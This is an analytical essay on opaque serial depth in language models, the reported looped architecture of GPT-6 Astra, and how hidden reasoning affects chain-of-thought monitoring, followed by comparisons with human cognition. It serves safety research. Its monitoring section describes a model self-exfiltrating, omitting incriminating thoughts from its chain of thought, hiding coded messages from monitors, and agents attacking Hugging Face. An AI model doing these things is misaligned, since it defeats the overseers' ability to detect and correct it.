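To compare such different designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate step. They treat the whole process of answering as one large circuit, in which the output of each pass connects to the inputs of later passes, and mark certain points in it as readable. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens.

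For each stretch between readable points, the definition takes the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Because the definition depends on the function and not the code, it doesn't matter whether normalisation counts as a layer. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, but any circuit that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

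Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part | Successive operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight; set negative results to zero | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights; add four products in two rounds; set negative results to zero | 4 |
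| Output | Multiply by weights; add four products in two rounds | 3 |

The total is 9. The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so they count only once.

The same method produced the bound of 11,662 given in the first section for the largest Gemma 3 model. For the smaller models, also at their maximum text lengths, the bounds are 4,490 (1 billion parameters), 6,206 (4 billion) and 8,754 (12 billion). The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its depth bound is only 2.6 times as high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that automates the counting. It overestimates the depth of these models by about 28% because it misses ways to merge operations.

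The differences between designs are far larger than those between sizes. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the number of entries in a vector, T the number of tokens, k the number of loops and C the number of hidden reasoning steps:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Transformer that loops all its layers | k · L · (log T + log D) |
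| Recurrent network with a general update | (L + T) · log D |
| Chain of hidden vectors, as in Coconut | C · L · (log T + log D) |
| Memory of vectors that the model can read and rewrite | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Doubling the number of hidden steps in a Coconut-style model doubles its depth. A permanent memory is a greater concern, because a model could store a vector, read it in another conversation, work on it further and store the result, and repeat this without limit. The third row overstates the depth of Mamba and DeltaNet, whose linear updates allow shallower circuits.

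The calculation depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or whether training mainly pushed the output to resemble human writing. They accept that both tests require judgement, and that even a readable point gives only a snapshot of the reasoning and may not explain it.

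### Which steps count as readable

Sheffield and colleagues turn the second test into a set of rules. An output counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must also not have added outputs that lack a meaning people understand, or changed the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.

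They also require that the error signal in training never pass backwards through the output. Ordinary training meets this requirement automatically, because picking a token is an all-or-nothing choice that training can't adjust by small amounts. A vector can be adjusted by small amounts, so training can gradually reshape it into whatever helps the next step, whether or not it means anything to people.

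The rules give these results:

| Intermediate step | Readable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Yes | The model learned the tokens from human text |
| Chain of thought that has become garbled in training | Yes | The tokens have the same origin |
| Coconut's vectors | No | They are not tokens |
| Invented symbols ("abstract chain of thought") | No | They never had a human meaning |
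| Weighted mixtures of several words | No | Human text contains nothing like them |
| Drafts of a text that the model revises as a whole (text diffusion) | Yes, if it passes on only tokens | Each draft consists of ordinary tokens |
| Text trained to encode a hidden vector | No | The words stand for another kind of data |

Without the last row, a developer could turn each hidden vector into a long passage of text, turn the text back into the vector, and claim that the model reasons in English. If the passage allowed a nearly perfect reconstruction of the vector, the system would work just like Coconut.

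The garbled chain is a harder case because the rules call it readable even though people may be unable to read it. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that a company can calculate from its plans before it trains a model, when nobody knows how training will change the model's writing style. The measure is useful for choosing a design, but a low value does not guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning. They therefore recommend tracking it alongside direct tests of monitoring and of what models can do without a chain.

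They also count operations differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Each gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 gates. A gate can therefore multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and set a negative result to zero, all in one step. Gemma 3 1B has 22 layers whose attention covers only the last 512 tokens, at a depth of 73 each, and 4 layers whose attention covers everything, at 79 each. Choosing the output token adds 32, for a total of

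22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

The other method gives 4,490 for the same network, so depths are comparable only when they come from the same method.

For a standard transformer, the Redwood measure is roughly

L · (4 · log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the text or the vectors changes this by only a few per cent, while doubling the layers doubles it.

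No open model that reasons in a written chain exceeds 17,000 on this measure. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. At the past rate of growth in training budgets, depth would increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. If Gemma 3 1B, a small model, took 1,000 Coconut-style hidden steps, its depth would be about two million. Looping the whole model twice would fall between these extremes, adding several years' worth of growth at once.

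The measure can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, scores high mainly because it repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers. The procedure adds 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200 to the depth, but each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Kimi K3, which uses a form of DeltaNet, also scores high relative to its number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues regard that as a real concern, though less of one than the same depth from stacked layers.

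### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

The argument over hidden depth became public on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improves the model's performance but makes it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim that this technique was recurrent depth, or looping, to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Researchers use the nickname "neuralese" for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

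According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

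Pachocki's figure rules out anything like a thousand hidden steps in a row. It is weaker evidence about smaller changes, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced.

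OpenAI has also reported that Astra is harder to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues cite Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, as evidence that people can learn substantially less from its chain of thought than from those of earlier models. They find the cause unclear but think greater depth could be an important part of it.

Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes Pachocki calling monitoring "fragile" and saying that it is getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Soha's *Mô hình AI mới của OpenAI khiến chuyên gia an ninh lo*, a Vietnamese report on the release, cites his explanation that stronger models can complete complex tasks with fewer written tokens or none, which leaves people less to read.

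The results without written steps support him on this point. Astra does far more in one pass than GPT-4 could, although by his account it is at most twice as deep. Doubling the depth is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, so better training has probably led the model to make more use of each layer. These results also make his figure less reassuring, because a model can move a lot of reasoning out of its text with little change in depth.

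### Extra layers or a first step

The best defence of a looped Astra is that a loop does nothing within a pass that extra layers couldn't do. A network that runs 60 layers twice is as deep as one with 120 separate layers, and both must output a token after the same number of steps. The looped network is also more limited in one way, because its second round reuses the same weights and so has no new stored facts to draw on. The loop should therefore cause no alarm if 120 separate layers wouldn't. The Redwood measure supports this argument, since it assigns both networks about the same depth.

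This equivalence holds for a small, fixed number of loops with separate caches. But adding loops is much easier than adding separate layers, which requires storing and training more weights. In a model like that of Geiping and colleagues, the operator can increase the number of loops after training, perhaps only for difficult questions. The maximum depth used in practice then matters more than the depth originally planned. If the loops also share a cache, the equivalence fails completely.

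Many critics worried more about what could follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn that OpenAI might normalize the technique, and that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could understand the models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, said the news, if true, was possibly the worst development for AI safety so far.

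Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said it was unclear how much harder Astra is to monitor, according to Soha. He feared that OpenAI would later scale up the recurrence and badly damage monitoring. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly also discussed the technique.

Pachocki's figure does not resolve this worry, because it applies only to current models. However, differences in training suggest a break between a model with two loops and one that never needs to write, though the critics sometimes treat the move from one to the other as gradual. A developer can add loops and still train on all positions in parallel, but each loop adds another full round of computation to every token. Feeding a vector from the top of the model back to the bottom at every token gives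 far more depth but rules out parallel training. Astra's reported loops therefore don't by themselves bring OpenAI much closer to solving that problem. They may still weaken a norm against trying, and a shared cache could offer an easier route.

According to Kahn, OpenAI promised to share more details of the architecture. A week after the report, Raschka (2026) still called it a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and in November Sheffield and colleagues still relied on press reports and Pachocki's statement. No public information establishes how many layers Astra repeats, how many times it repeats them, or whether the repetitions share a cache.

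### What this means for monitoring

Sheffield and colleagues argue for low hidden depth by pointing to harmful tasks that take a lot of serial thought. For example, a model that wanted to start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company would probably have to form a plan, notice problems and revise it. It could consider many ideas in parallel, but each revision depends on the one before. If a single pass is too short for this, a monitor has a chance to find some of the planning in the text.

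Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

A shallow model that stops writing its thoughts down can no longer finish the task, whereas a model with a deep hidden channel can leave an incriminating thought out of the text and still use it. Training could unintentionally encourage such omissions, for instance if developers repeatedly correct behaviour that a monitor has flagged in the text. A deep model might still write honestly because of a learned tendency, but its design would not require this.

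Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies of tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to succeed at these tasks while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. This is encouraging evidence that the chain of thought is informative when a model needs it for the task, though the studies tested models available in 2025. In theory, a transformer could also hide messages in ordinary-looking text so that no monitor could detect them, and training it to do so would probably succeed eventually.

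Paraphrasing can help detect such codes. If another model rewords each reasoning step and the first model still reaches the same answers, the first model probably wasn't relying on a code in the wording. The paraphrasing has to happen often, because otherwise a model could finish a long stretch of coded reasoning and state only the result in plain words. Sheffield and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which models trained on paraphrased reasoning did about as well as models trained on the original. They also report that paraphrasing can moderately lower performance in models not trained for it, for instance by removing words that express doubt.

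Serial depth also does not measure how much hidden work many models can do together. A thousand agents that exchange vectors could search for a plan in parallel, with a chain of serial steps not much longer than one agent's. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

They also suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a published model's depth, counting both the same way. Pachocki's statement nearly does this, but it uses GPT-4, whose design is secret, as the reference point. A multiple of Gemma 3's depth would reveal little about Astra's design and would let outsiders compare Astra's depth with that of every open model.

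## How human thinking differs

A person can think of a number and keep it in mind for several minutes without saying or writing anything. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3, a Google model, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply to guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". In its fast mode, the model replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three replies. The version that reasons in writing chose 42 before its first reply, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

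A transformer could avoid both mistakes. In the first game, it can play consistently without choosing a number, as long as each reply fits the earlier ones. In the second game, the number was already in the text. But the human player has an easier job, because the chosen number stays in the brain between guesses.

Mozer and colleagues describe the brain as a system whose state at each moment depends on its previous state and on new input (s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)). The state can keep changing when no new input arrives and the person says nothing. A standard transformer computes only when it processes a token, so once it has read the prompt, it has to generate a token to get another pass.

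Researchers have found neurons in monkeys that hold information in this way. *Mnemonic Coding of Visual Space in the Monkey's Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic, 1989) describes an experiment in which monkeys were trained to remember where a light had flashed and to look there only after a delay of a few seconds. Some neurons at the front of the brain kept firing throughout the delay, and which ones fired depended on the light's location. The monkeys retained this information until they needed it, without making any response during the delay.

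### Neural steps in three minutes

Feldman and Ballard (1982) pointed out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people can carry out complex behaviour, such as recognising a picture, in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore has to get from image to response in about a hundred successive steps. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* reports that the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were far less general. The brain can manage with so few because roughly 100 billion neurons work at the same time.

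A quick human reaction therefore resembles a forward pass, with an enormous amount of parallel work and little depth. But the brain doesn't have to stop after a hundred steps. Three minutes are 180 seconds, which leaves room for 18,000 successive steps of 10 milliseconds or 36,000 of 5 milliseconds. If one layer counted as one neural step, a 100-layer transformer would need 180 to 360 passes for a chain of that length. (Three minutes is also roughly GPT-5.5's time horizon without written reasoning.)

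Nobody knows how many neural steps correspond to one transformer layer. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron. But a single transformer layer contains dozens of elementary operations in sequence. The neural count is also an upper limit, like the depth bounds for models, because it is the number of steps that fit into the available time, and much of the brain's activity may only maintain what is already there.

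### Second looks at difficult pictures

The hundred-step argument doesn't settle whether signals in the brain go straight through or loop back. Researchers have studied this most closely in the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that identifies objects. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* notes that at least one other connection runs alongside every feedforward connection in the stream, so the stream is better described as a highly recurrent network. Feedback can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, so even a quick reaction leaves time for several loops.

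The brain seems to recognise clear pictures of ordinary objects mostly through a single forward sweep of visual processing. *Beyond core object recognition* cites behavioural, neural and modelling studies that support this, but adds that partly hidden objects probably need more processing.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, looked for pictures that a single feedforward sweep can't handle. They found hundreds that primates recognised much better than feedforward image-recognition networks did, and chose as controls pictures that both recognised equally well. They then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last area of the ventral stream, while monkeys looked at the pictures, and tested when a simple decoder could identify the object from the neural activity. The decoder could do so about 30 milliseconds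 later for the difficult pictures than for the controls.

The feedforward networks also fitted the early activity much better than the late activity. Their top layers explained about 50% of the picture-driven variation at the start of the response but less than 20% from 150 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when many of the difficult pictures became readable.

A delay alone doesn't prove that feedback is responsible, since difficult pictures might just take longer to process in the forward direction. In a follow-up experiment, Kar and DiCarlo (2021, *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*) used a drug to silence part of an area that exchanges signals with the inferior temporal cortex. This damaged the late part of the response and made the monkeys worse at the pictures that depend on it, which strengthens the case for feedback.

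Kar and colleagues also found that very deep feedforward networks and shallow recurrent networks both predicted the late activity better than shallower feedforward networks did. Extra layers can therefore replace a few loops of recurrence, as they can in transformers. The brain's advantage is that it can keep reusing the same neurons for as long as a picture requires. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* notes that people generally do better when they have more time.

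Response times also fit this account. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, 20 people decided whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. The times recurrent networks took on the same pictures predicted the human times better than those of feedforward networks, even though the feedforward networks could stop at an intermediate layer. A looped transformer with a variable number of loops resembles this kind of vision more closely than a standard transformer does.

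### Why conscious steps are slower

Vision experiments cover a fraction of a second, and three minutes of thought are not just 600 such intervals in a row. People seem to make choices about what to do next one at a time.

Harold Pashler reviewed the evidence in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). In a typical experiment, a person presses one key to report the pitch of a tone and another to identify a letter that appears soon after the tone. The closer together the two signals are, the longer the second response takes. Suppose the person needs 100 milliseconds to perceive each signal, 150 to choose a response and 150 to carry it out, or 400 in total. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has recognised it by 150 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the tone until 250. Choosing the second response has to wait 100 milliseconds, so that response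 takes 500 milliseconds instead of 400.

This explanation predicts that making the letter slightly harder to see will hardly delay the response when the signals are close together, because the extra time needed to see it falls within the wait. Experiments have confirmed this, which suggests that the delay comes from choosing a response rather than from seeing the letter. But *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher et al., 2001) found that some people lose almost all of the delay after practice on simple tasks.

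*The Human Turing Machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) builds a theory of extended reasoning around this bottleneck. In this theory, many possible next operations compete in parallel as groups of neurons accumulate evidence for each. The winner changes the contents of memory or the focus of attention, and the competition starts again from the new state. The brain thus runs a slow serial program, with a great deal of parallel work in each step.

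This program has far fewer steps than there are neural steps. In ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition developed by John Anderson and colleagues, each operation takes 50 milliseconds, so 3,600 fit into three minutes. At 200 milliseconds per operation, only 900 fit. These figures are probably more relevant to a long calculation than the 18,000 to 36,000 neural steps, although they depend on what counts as one operation.

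In *The Cognitive Architecture for Chaining of Two Mental Operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) tested the shortest possible chain by showing people a digit and asking them to add or subtract two, then decide whether the result was larger or smaller than five. People mostly did the steps in order, but they began the comparison too early and at first used the digit on the screen instead of the result. When adding two to 4, for example, the result is 6, which is larger than five, but the early comparison favours "smaller". When the digit appeared too briefly for people to see it consciously, it could still influence each operation separately, but not the two in sequence.

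People also have trouble combining steps without time and attention. A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may well blurt out "Dallas". But the person can then pause and silently recall the capital of Texas, whereas a standard transformer that answers immediately must do this second lookup in the layers left after the first.

### Thinking without words

A person thinking silently could still be talking to themselves in their head. If so, human thought would depend on words much as a model's long calculations depend on tokens.

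*Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, including its language areas. The men had severe trouble with grammar, including sentences in which only word order shows who did what to whom. They could still do subtraction in which order matters, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and work out expressions with brackets. They had trouble with number words but could use written digits.

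The result is strong evidence that exact calculation in adults doesn't need the grammar of ordinary language. The men had learned arithmetic before their injuries, so the result doesn't show that they could have learned it without language. They also worked with written symbols, so the study is a better test of whether calculation depends on words than of whether it depends on any external notation.

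Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed the wider evidence in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. Some people who have lost most of their language can still reason about causes, play chess and understand what others are thinking. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code, and other areas become active instead. Conversely, some people speak fluently despite serious intellectual disabilities.

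Brain scans can miss brief or weak activity, and the review mostly concerns whether a kind of thinking is possible without language, so language could still help with that thinking. Even so, a person solving a problem silently isn't necessarily reciting sentences.

People also differ in how much inner speech they have. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The adults with little inner speech did worse at remembering words in order and at judging from pictures whether two words rhyme. They did just as well at switching between tasks, where earlier researchers had expected inner speech to help. The groups were based on self-reports, which may not be very accurate, and the study did not test long chains of reasoning.

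### What inner speech is good for

Experimenters can also suppress inner speech in people who normally use it, by having them repeat a word such as "the" aloud while they work. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Task Switching*, did this while people alternated between adding and subtracting. People switched more slowly, particularly when the page didn't show which operation came next. Inner speech seems to help people remind themselves what to do, as a plus or minus sign on the page also does.

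The effect extends beyond arithmetic. In *Is Problem Solving Dependent on Language?*, Baldo, Dronkers and colleagues (2005) used a card-sorting test in which people have to discover the sorting rule, which changes without warning. Stroke patients with worse language did worse on the test, as did healthy people who had to keep repeating a word. The healthy group is better evidence because a large stroke can damage both reasoning and language, although repeating a word may itself take some attention.

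Inner speech is most clearly useful for storing information. In the theory of working memory that Baddeley and Hitch introduced in 1974, people keep words and digits available by silently repeating them. The stored sounds fade within about two seconds, so people can hold roughly as much as they can say in that time. The brain produces each repetition and then takes it back in, which makes this the closest human counterpart to a model that reads its own tokens. The main difference is that a written token stays without being repeated.

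### Multiplying 478 by 63 in the head

People may have enough time for thousands of mental steps, but a calculation with only seven can defeat them. Here is the school method for 478 × 63, with the number of digits that a person has to remember after each step, including any digits of the problem that are still needed:

| Step | Calculation | Results to remember | Digits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
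| 1 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 4, carry 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 × 7 + 2 = 23 | 34, carry 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 | 1434 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 1434; 8, carry 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 × 7 + 4 = 46 | 1434; 68, carry 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 × 4 + 4 = 28 | 1434; 2868 | 8 |
| 7 | 1,434 + 28,680 = 30,114 | 30114 | 5 |

No step is harder than 6 × 8 until the final addition. But after the fourth step, the person has to remember nine digits and what each one is for. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits if they do nothing else. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) put the limit at about four items when people can't rehearse or group them.

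When working on paper, the person needs to remember only the carry and the current place in the calculation, and can read the rest from the page. A model gets the same benefit from writing down the order of the cups after each move.

People make more errors in mental arithmetic when the task puts more load on memory. In *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic*, Hitch (1978) had people add multi-digit numbers that they had only heard. They made more mistakes when more steps came between hearing or working out a digit and using it. In *Separate Roles for Executive and Phonological Components of Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic*, Fürst and Hitch (2000) separated the role of inner speech from the rest of the work. Repeating a word aloud disrupted addition when the numbers disappeared after a short time, but not when they stayed in view. Participants apparently used inner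 speech to remember the numbers, and did not need it when they could still see them. A different second task, which required planning and switching, interfered with carrying.

Because their working memory is small, people also choose methods that reduce the load on it. To find 478 × 63, someone who notices that 478 is 480 − 2 can work out 480 × 63 = 30,240 and subtract 126 to get 30,114, without holding two long rows of digits in mind.

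Practice can change how people store intermediate results. On a physical abacus, each column represents one digit, with one bead worth five and four worth one each. Some children learn to calculate by imagining an abacus and moving its beads. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus*, tested such children in India and concluded that they store the picture column by column in visual memory, which limits how many columns they can handle. Having to listen to and repeat speech while calculating disrupted these children much less than it disrupted people without the training. The children were following a sequence of exact steps and keeping the intermediate results in a nonverbal form.

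Long-term memory can help as well. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980), a student increased the number of digits he could repeat from seven to 79 over more than 200 hours of practice, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. He did not become equally good with letters, so he had gained a skill with digits rather than a larger memory.

In 1936, Alan Turing modeled computation on a human clerk with a limited number of states of mind and an unlimited supply of squared paper. Without the paper, the clerk is a finite automaton, which can keep track of five cups through any number of moves but can't multiply numbers of arbitrary length. A transformer answering in one pass is limited in almost the opposite way, because it can consult every digit of a long prompt exactly but has few steps in which to use them.

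Real people do worse than the clerk because their attention wanders and their errors accumulate. Most couldn't follow cups for an hour without a mistake. But they fail by forgetting or slipping, not by running out of steps at a particular number of moves, and they can carry on afterwards.

### Response times and the length of written reasoning

If people and models spend more effort on the same problems, they may be solving them in similar ways. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) measured people's effort by response time and models' effort by the number of tokens in the chain of thought. They didn't time the models because a model's response time depends mostly on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

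The published study covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits and in words, two kinds of logic problem, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about causes, and puzzles in which people infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and the grid puzzles the most. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the length of the model's reasoning and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task. The correlation between the task averages was 0.97.

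The second number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and almost any measure of work would rank a grid puzzle above a short sum. The correlation within tasks is better evidence because it compares problems of the same kind. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so length accounts for about a third of the variation in a typical task.

Reading time may explain some of the relation between human response time and the number of reasoning tokens a model uses. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, people chose the better explanation for an event, and problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with their response time. Reading time does not explain the whole relation, because the relation remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, after the researchers controlled for length.

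*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* found a similar relation for content moderation decisions. But *Pseudowords as probes*, which used 50 items made from invented words, found no general match across the reasoning models, although o4-mini did write more tokens on items that took people longer. The correspondence seems to depend on both the task and the model.

The strongest objection comes from changing the length of the reasoning directly. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks, with settings ranging from no written reasoning to the highest effort. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues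 suggest that models may simply have learned from training data that harder-looking problems come with longer solutions.

If removing the chain of thought barely affects accuracy, the model can solve most of those problems in a single pass. The number of tokens then can't measure how much serial work the answer required. It may still reflect the model's estimate of the problem's difficulty, which would be enough to produce a correlation with the time people take.

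Hu and Wang defend the correspondence by comparing arithmetic problems in more detail. They tested whether two OpenAI models write more when a sum involves subtraction, carrying, a third number or a second digit. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people reliably when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A model that just wrote long answers to everything wouldn't show this pattern.

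However, the 48 comparisons provide much less evidence than 48 independent ones would. They are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, and changing the setting had almost no effect on the length of the arithmetic traces. The correlation with human time therefore unsurprisingly stayed the same across settings. Hu and Wang also report that their statistical tests for a difference were inconclusive.

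They also cite an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which is more useful against the idea of copied solution lengths. Smaller models learned by imitating the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, and the average correlation with human time fell from 0.64 in the originals to 0.34 in the imitators. So imitation alone reproduces the pattern poorly, and learning from success and failure probably contributes to it.

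Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that people and models use the same method. A person and a calculator program that both add from right to left will take longer on longer sums, whether they use inner speech, imagined beads or electronic circuits. Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues accept this and argue that the similarity lies in how effort is allocated, not in the steps themselves.

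People and models can take very different steps to solve the same problem. The Decoder describes a checkerboard problem that a person solved with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens before it reached a similar abstraction, listing coordinates one by one, moving back and forth between hypotheses and checking them repeatedly. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts at a given puzzle tend to last longer than their failed ones, while models tend to write more when they fail.

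### Is a chain of thought like inner speech?

A model's chain of thought resembles human inner speech in that both consist of words and both help with multi-step problems. De Varda told MIT News that it is as if the models were talking to themselves. The comparison combines two claims that need separate evidence: that the words carry the intermediate results, and that the reasoning could not get any deeper without them.

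The first claim is partly true of people and often true of models. Someone who silently repeats "1434" while multiplying by 6 is using words to carry a result, and will lose it if something interrupts the repetition. A standard transformer has to use its text this way when a task needs more steps than fit in one pass. On easier problems, probably including most of those Vankov and colleagues used, the text may carry nothing the model needs.

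De Varda and Fedorenko argue that the models' real computation probably doesn't happen in language either, because the written reasoning can contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right. That is plausible within each forward pass, but new results still have to go through tokens between passes, whether or not the text makes sense to a reader.

A standard transformer stops computing when it stops writing, but a person can keep reasoning without inner speech. Children who use a mental abacus work through successive steps without relying on words, and patients studied by Varley and colleagues could calculate with very little grammar. A person who stops talking to themselves loses some reminders and a convenient way to store information, but their brain keeps changing state.

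A chain of thought is in some ways more like working on paper than like inner speech. Both are outside the system that does the thinking, keep an exact record, and can be read by someone else. But people and transformers need them for different reasons. A person multiplying 478 by 63 has plenty of time for the seven steps but writes them down because nine digits are too many to remember. A transformer can keep all the digits in its cache, but may have too few layers to finish the steps in one forward pass.

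People can also work silently through problems that need little memory. Someone choosing a chess move can spend ten minutes considering replies and rejecting them before touching a piece. Mozer and colleagues object to chain of thought partly because it makes models write out inferences that people make automatically, such as which kind of "bank" a story is about, and they call this use of it a "cop out". The objection is reasonable if the aim is a model that thinks as people do, or one that wastes less computation. It is weaker if the concern is what models can achieve, because writing lets them take as many further steps as they have room for.
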